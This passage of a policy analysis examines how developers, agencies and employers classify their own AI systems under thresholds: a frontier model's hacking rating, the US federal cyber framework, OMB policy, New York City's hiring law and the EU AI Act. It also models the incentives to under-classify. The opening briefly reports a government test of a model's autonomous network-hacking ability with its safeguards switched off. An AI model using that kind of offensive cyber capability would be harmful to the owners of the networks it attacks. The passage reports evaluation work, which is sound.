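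Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the tests' limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Turning off the safeguards is a reasonable way to test what a model can do, since someone who steals the model or a clever user might get around them. The head start matters more, because the Critical definition allows the model to be given only a broad goal. A test on one simulated network also cannot show that a model can attack many real systems.

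The institute published this evidence three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so it was less useful for that model. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from November 10 to 13, but the public could read the results only after launch. Outside tests are most useful for checking a classification when they can still delay a release, and here that depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

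### The federal threshold

The US government adopted its own capability threshold on June 2, 2026. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

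Participation is voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release, although some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public could not use them until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 instead of releasing it openly as planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework voluntary "in name only". A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI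 models* (2026).

The think tank's argument about the practical effect is persuasive, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products will treat a request almost as an order. The government may still have been right about the risk, and the think tank concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. GPT-5.6 is harder for the government to defend, because officials were apparently willing to hold the model back even though OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical under its own framework.

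#### A threshold outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it, so public knowledge of it comes mostly from reporting. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities but exempts American open models, which anyone can download and modify. People familiar with the framework told the Journal that developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

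The exemption is defensible only while open American models are much weaker at hacking than closed ones. A company can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If an open model reached Astra's level, the framework as reported would exempt the model that was hardest to control.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records came to 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that officials refused despite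 a September agreement with the group. Conner (2026) had already noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models were covered or who could see the framework.

There are good reasons to keep the test items secret. A published hacking test may end up in a model's training data, which is why OpenAI had to build a new one, and the NSA's questions might reveal flaws the agency knows about. Neither reason explains why the public cannot read the definition of a covered model, the exemptions or the steps a developer must follow.

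A secret threshold can still influence the companies that officials brief. It may make them more cautious, since a developer unsure where the threshold is has reason to ask first. But a smaller developer may not know to ask, and a company that believes officials have misclassified its model has no published standard to cite. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model left out of oversight fell below the threshold, received an exemption or belonged to a company the administration favored. The FDA governed software for years with a draft it never finalized, but companies could read that draft.

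New York, by contrast, exempts incident reports from its public records law but makes its 10^26 threshold public, so anyone can ask why a company has not registered. The White House could similarly publish its definition and a list of covered models while keeping the NSA's tests classified. If it also published the date of each decision, outsiders could see whether officials had designated a model as covered before or after asking its developer to hold it back.

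## Who classifies, who checks, and how the rules could be harder to game

OpenAI classified its own model, and a government institute later tested whether the rating was right. Few self-classifications get such a check. A software company, federal agency or employer usually decides whether its own system crosses a threshold, and the decision stands unless someone outside questions it.

### Who can overrule a classification

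| Rule | Who classifies first | Who can overrule | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | The maker | FDA, through letters, court action or a formal order | Report a problem to FDA, or sue after harm |
| OMB policy | An agency official | The agency's chief AI officer | Nothing under the policy itself if the use is not labeled high-impact |
| New York City hiring law | The employer | The city's consumer and worker agency | Complain to that agency |
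| EU AI Act | The developer | A national regulator | Complain to that regulator |

A company that is unsure whether its software is a device doesn't have to ask FDA, but it can file a formal request for information, which FDA has to answer within 60 days. If FDA disagrees with a company after the product is on sale, it can send a warning letter, as it did to WHOOP, and can then ask a court to seize the product or stop its sale. FDA needs a formal order only to regulate software that meets the terms of Congress's exclusion. It can use these powers only on products it has noticed.

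Federal agencies classify the AI tools they themselves want to use. An agency's chief AI officer can overrule an official who decides that a use is not high-impact, but OMB also expects the chief AI officer to promote AI adoption. OMB encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a program's results assess and accept the risks of its AI. An official under pressure to clear a backlog of benefit claims could therefore help decide whether a tool for clearing it needs months of testing.

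OMB requires an independent reviewer only for the impact assessment, which an agency writes after it has classified a use as high-impact. If the agency decides that a use is not high-impact, no independent reviewer has to check that decision, and OMB's memo sets out no procedure for reversing it.

Agencies also differ in how well they can check themselves. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers have their own technical staff, while others combine the job with unrelated duties. The General Services Administration has a safety team that reviews potentially high-impact uses. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which has far fewer resources, was still developing its procedures.

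The people affected have little say in how a system is classified. OMB states that its memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who is refused a benefit can't rely on the memo to argue in court that the agency should have labeled its software high-impact. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still give that person a case.

There is little evidence on how often anyone checks a classification, and most of it is discouraging. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI policies of the time. It also found that nearly half of agencies had failed to publish the required inventories. Those figures predate both of OMB's risk thresholds. More recently, the SBA's inspector general disputed the agency's classification of its fraud pilot, but had to do so without a public inventory entry.

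New York's state comptroller found similar gaps. An audit of four state agencies found no inventory of their AI, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. City & State (2026) reported that a later audit looked at New York City's government, which relies on its agencies to report the AI they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A longer list helps, but it doesn't show whether the agencies left anything out.

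### When under-classifying pays

A simple model shows why checks matter. Suppose that complying with the duties above a threshold costs *C*. An organization that wrongly classifies its system below the threshold saves that money, but there is a probability *p* that someone finds out. It then loses *F*, which includes any fine, legal fees and the cost of doing the skipped work late. If money is all that counts, under-classifying pays when:

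*C* > *p* × *F*

The table starts with a compliance cost of $200,000, a 2% chance of detection and a loss of $1 million, then changes one thing at a time.

| Rule (all figures invented) | Saving | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Net gain from under-classifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Five times the audits | $200,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
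| Five times the penalty | $200,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Graded duties | $120,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| All three | $120,000 | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | –$380,000 |

Each change on its own still leaves a gain of $100,000 from under-classifying. Increasing audits and penalties together works much better because the formula multiplies them. With five times as many audits and five times the penalty, the expected loss is 25 times as high, and under-classifying would cost the organization $300,000 on average, even without graded duties.

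A regulator can easily write higher penalties into a rule, but they also punish honest mistakes. Suppose a company sincerely believes its borderline tool is below the threshold, but sees a 10% chance that a regulator will disagree and fine it $5 million. It would rather spend $200,000 on compliance than accept an expected loss of $500,000. That spending is worthwhile if the tool is risky, but otherwise it is wasted.

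Graded duties reduce the reward for understating a system's risk. Under a single threshold, a system just above the line requires $200,000 of work and a system just below it requires none. A regulator could add a middle tier for borderline systems, with testing and monitoring that cost $80,000. Moving a risky system down one tier would then save only $120,000. Moving it down two would still save the full $200,000, but the agency would have to pass off a fraud score as something like an email sorter, which an auditor would easily notice. The drawbacks are that some systems that used to require no work would now require $80,000 of it, and that there would be a second threshold to argue about.

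Federal agencies don't face fines under OMB's policy. If an agency caught under-classifying only has to do the work it skipped, *F* equals *C*, and under-classifying pays whenever the chance of detection is below 100%. OMB's requirement to stop using non-compliant AI would change this if someone enforced it. Suppose a tool saves an agency $50,000 a month, and the skipped work costs $200,000 and takes six months. Being caught would then cost $500,000, including $300,000 in lost savings, and under-classifying would pay only if the chance of detection were below 40%.

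The model leaves out reputation, professional duty and honest mistakes. A hospital supplier whose hidden risks reach the newspapers may lose more in sales than any regulator could fine it. Doctors, engineers and officials have professional duties, and many would refuse to sign a false description however much it saved. The model also doesn't cover people who misread the rule, since they don't know they are taking a risk.

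Some companies want their products to be above the threshold. FDA clearance lets a company make medical claims that the maker of a wellness product has to avoid, and it can reassure hospitals. If clearance costs $3 million but brings in $4 million of extra profit, the company has a reason to seek it even if nobody would catch it selling without clearance. A federal agency gets no comparable reward for labeling a use high-impact, so it needs outside checks more than such a company does.

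### New York City's hiring law

Researchers have closely studied the results of self-classification under New York City's Local Law 144. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

New York City's AI hiring law defines the tools it covers narrowly. A tool is covered if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules count a tool as doing so only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other factors.

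Suppose an employer bases a hiring decision 40% on a software score, 35% on an interview and 25% on experience. The tool is covered because its score has more weight than any other criterion. If the employer changes the weights of the score and the interview to 38% each, the tool is no longer covered, even though hardly any applicant's result would change. Under OMB's wording, the score could still be "a principal basis" for the decision.

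#### What 391 employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues examined how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

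The researchers could not infer that the 95% of employers without a posted audit had broken the law. Such an employer might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. Although they could count the employers that complied, they could not determine how many were required to.

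The researchers also wrote to employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which let it avoid the law's duties. That is a legitimate response, and may be a good one if the tool was biased.

The published results looked suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

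One explanation is that employers kept bad results to themselves. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in those interviews said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit even though Local Law 144 doesn't forbid biased tools, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue under federal discrimination law.

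Legal risk of this kind raises the cost of complying. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an audit and notices cost $50,000, that fine would deter an employer from skipping them if the employer saw more than a 9% chance of being caught. If publishing the audit also brought an expected $100,000 in legal costs, that chance would have to exceed 27%.

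A later, much larger search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Some of that software only stores applications, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also attributes the law's limited effect to employers' freedom to decide whether it covers them.

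That paper also describes a separate problem with the audits themselves. The city's example calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two companies that use the same tool. At one company, 50 men and 30 women advance, a ratio of 0.6. At the other, 30 men and 50 women advance. The merged data would show 80 men and 80 women advancing, a ratio of 1, even though each company's results heavily favored one sex.

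#### The comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites the public to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But an applicant who gets a rejection email can't tell whether software scored the application or how much weight the score had.

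Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council in June 2025 that her department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In December 2025, the state comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. Auditors had phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

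The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Employers have little reason to fear a check by a regulator that misses most of what another reviewer finds in the same documents.

Researchers found all 32 companies through the bias audits they had published, so each company had either accepted that the law applied to it or published an audit as a precaution. The review could not catch an employer that had wrongly decided it was outside the law and published nothing.

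The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt write. It promised better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is circular, because a department that doesn't look for violations won't have much evidence of them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

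Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and a department with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the model's terms, *p* is rising. But the definition hasn't changed, so an employer can still leave the law's scope by adjusting a weight.

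### Europe's exemption for listed uses

The EU's AI Act starts from a stronger presumption. It lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and treats AI intended for them as high-risk. Article 6(3) then exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

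- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and does not replace or influence the earlier judgment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

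"Preparatory" could be read broadly, and a company might argue that a program that ranks job applicants only prepares the file for a recruiter. The act prevents this by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, however carefully a recruiter reviews the ranking. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as a person's likely performance at work. The US hiring memo, by contrast, lets agencies keep some ranking software below the federal threshold if an official reviews it properly.

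A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system and give them to a national regulator on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, which regulators can use to decide which exempted systems to check. They can fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk requirements. For a large company, fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company with a turnover of €1 billion faced a 2% chance of the maximum fine, its expected loss would be €600,000, more than the compliance cost in the model.

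The 2026 amendment to the act delayed all this. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had also proposed to end registration for exempted systems while keeping the written assessment. Lawmakers appear to have kept registration. If so, they were right, because without it a regulator would have to discover an exempted system before it could ask for the reasons for the exemption.

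The Commission has tried to reduce honest mistakes by publishing examples. Article 6 required it to publish guidelines by February 2026, but it didn't release a draft until May 19. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them.

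Examples help small companies that can't afford a lawyer, but a developer that wants to avoid the duties could describe its system in the words of an exempt example and leave out the feature that makes it different. Regulators will therefore still need to test some systems rather than rely on developers' descriptions.

### Repairs, and what each would catch

Publishing the reasons for a classification is the easiest fix, since the organization should already have written them down. It lets outsiders catch misreadings of the rule. Local Law 144 covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion, even if the employer doesn't rely on it alone. Wright and colleagues nevertheless found employers that told applicants they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, as if this put them outside the law. Anyone who knew the definition could spot the error from the employer's statement. Critics of Homeland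 Security's border towers used the department's published reason in the same way.

Publishing the reasons for a classification doesn't reveal whether the description of what the software does is false. The reasons are also of little use if nobody can find them or the owner can quietly replace them. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting new bias audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. They recommend a central repository, standard formats and preserved copies. For federal AI, OMB could do most of this by adding a field for the reasons to its inventory form and keeping every version.

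A reviewer who works inside the organization but does not own the project would catch more, because they can ask for a demonstration. Federal agencies already have such reviewers check impact assessments, and the General Services Administration's safety team reviews potentially high-impact uses. OMB could require the same review for every use that an agency presumed high-impact and then decided was not. The 2025 inventory listed 110 of these, which one reviewer could check in about a year at two days each. A colleague may hesitate to delay a popular project, so the reviewer should report to someone other than the official who wants the tool.

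Neither repair would catch a risky system that nobody flagged, so an auditor also has to check a random sample of systems below the threshold. The 2025 federal inventory has about 3,050 uses that agencies neither labeled nor presumed high-impact, and a 5% sample would cover about 153 of them. If the auditor found no mistakes in the sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%, or about 60 uses. But officials would know that any classification might be checked, and the public would get its first reliable estimate of how many risky uses agencies miss.

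Random audits of this kind are the most important fix that regulators have hardly tried. New York City's department declined to look beyond complaints, and the FDA keeps no list of non-device software to sample from. The SBA inspector general's review shows that outside auditors can question a classification, but one disputed pilot doesn't show how common misclassification is.

Reclassifying a system after an incident takes fewer staff because the regulator already knows where to look. But it comes too late for the first person harmed, and it works only if someone connects the harm to the software. FDA does not appear to have used its power to bring excluded software back under device law, and an agency's chief AI officer doesn't have to reopen a classification after a failure. OMB could require a new decision within 30 days of a serious complaint. Its memo already sets the same deadline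 for reporting determinations after a significant change to a system.

Light duties for uses below the threshold would supply the information that all these checks need. An agency could name an official responsible for each use, describe the use in a paragraph and keep a record of known errors. If this took two hours per use, the roughly 3,050 federal uses would need about 6,100 hours, or three to four staff-years across the government. The federal inventory and the incident reports that California and New York require from smaller frontier developers are already versions of this idea. The duties have to stay light, because agencies will have a reason to leave uses off the inventory if the duties grow into a second set of impact assessments.

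Changing the test itself could remove some opportunities for gaming. Wright and colleagues propose that New York's law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An employer could then no longer avoid the law by lowering a weight from 40% to 38%. The drawback is that the law would also cover scores that recruiters ignore. Europe's profiling exception is the closest existing rule, but it will not be tried in practice until the high-risk duties apply.

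Observed use could then decide how strict the duties are for a covered tool. No regime in this comparison sets its threshold mainly by measured behavior, although the federal hiring memo takes some account of it. An agency could start every scoring tool under the full duties and qualify for lighter ones if six months of logs show that staff open the files and often correct the software. Staff might learn to click on files without reading them, so the agency should also plant errors and check whether staff catch them.
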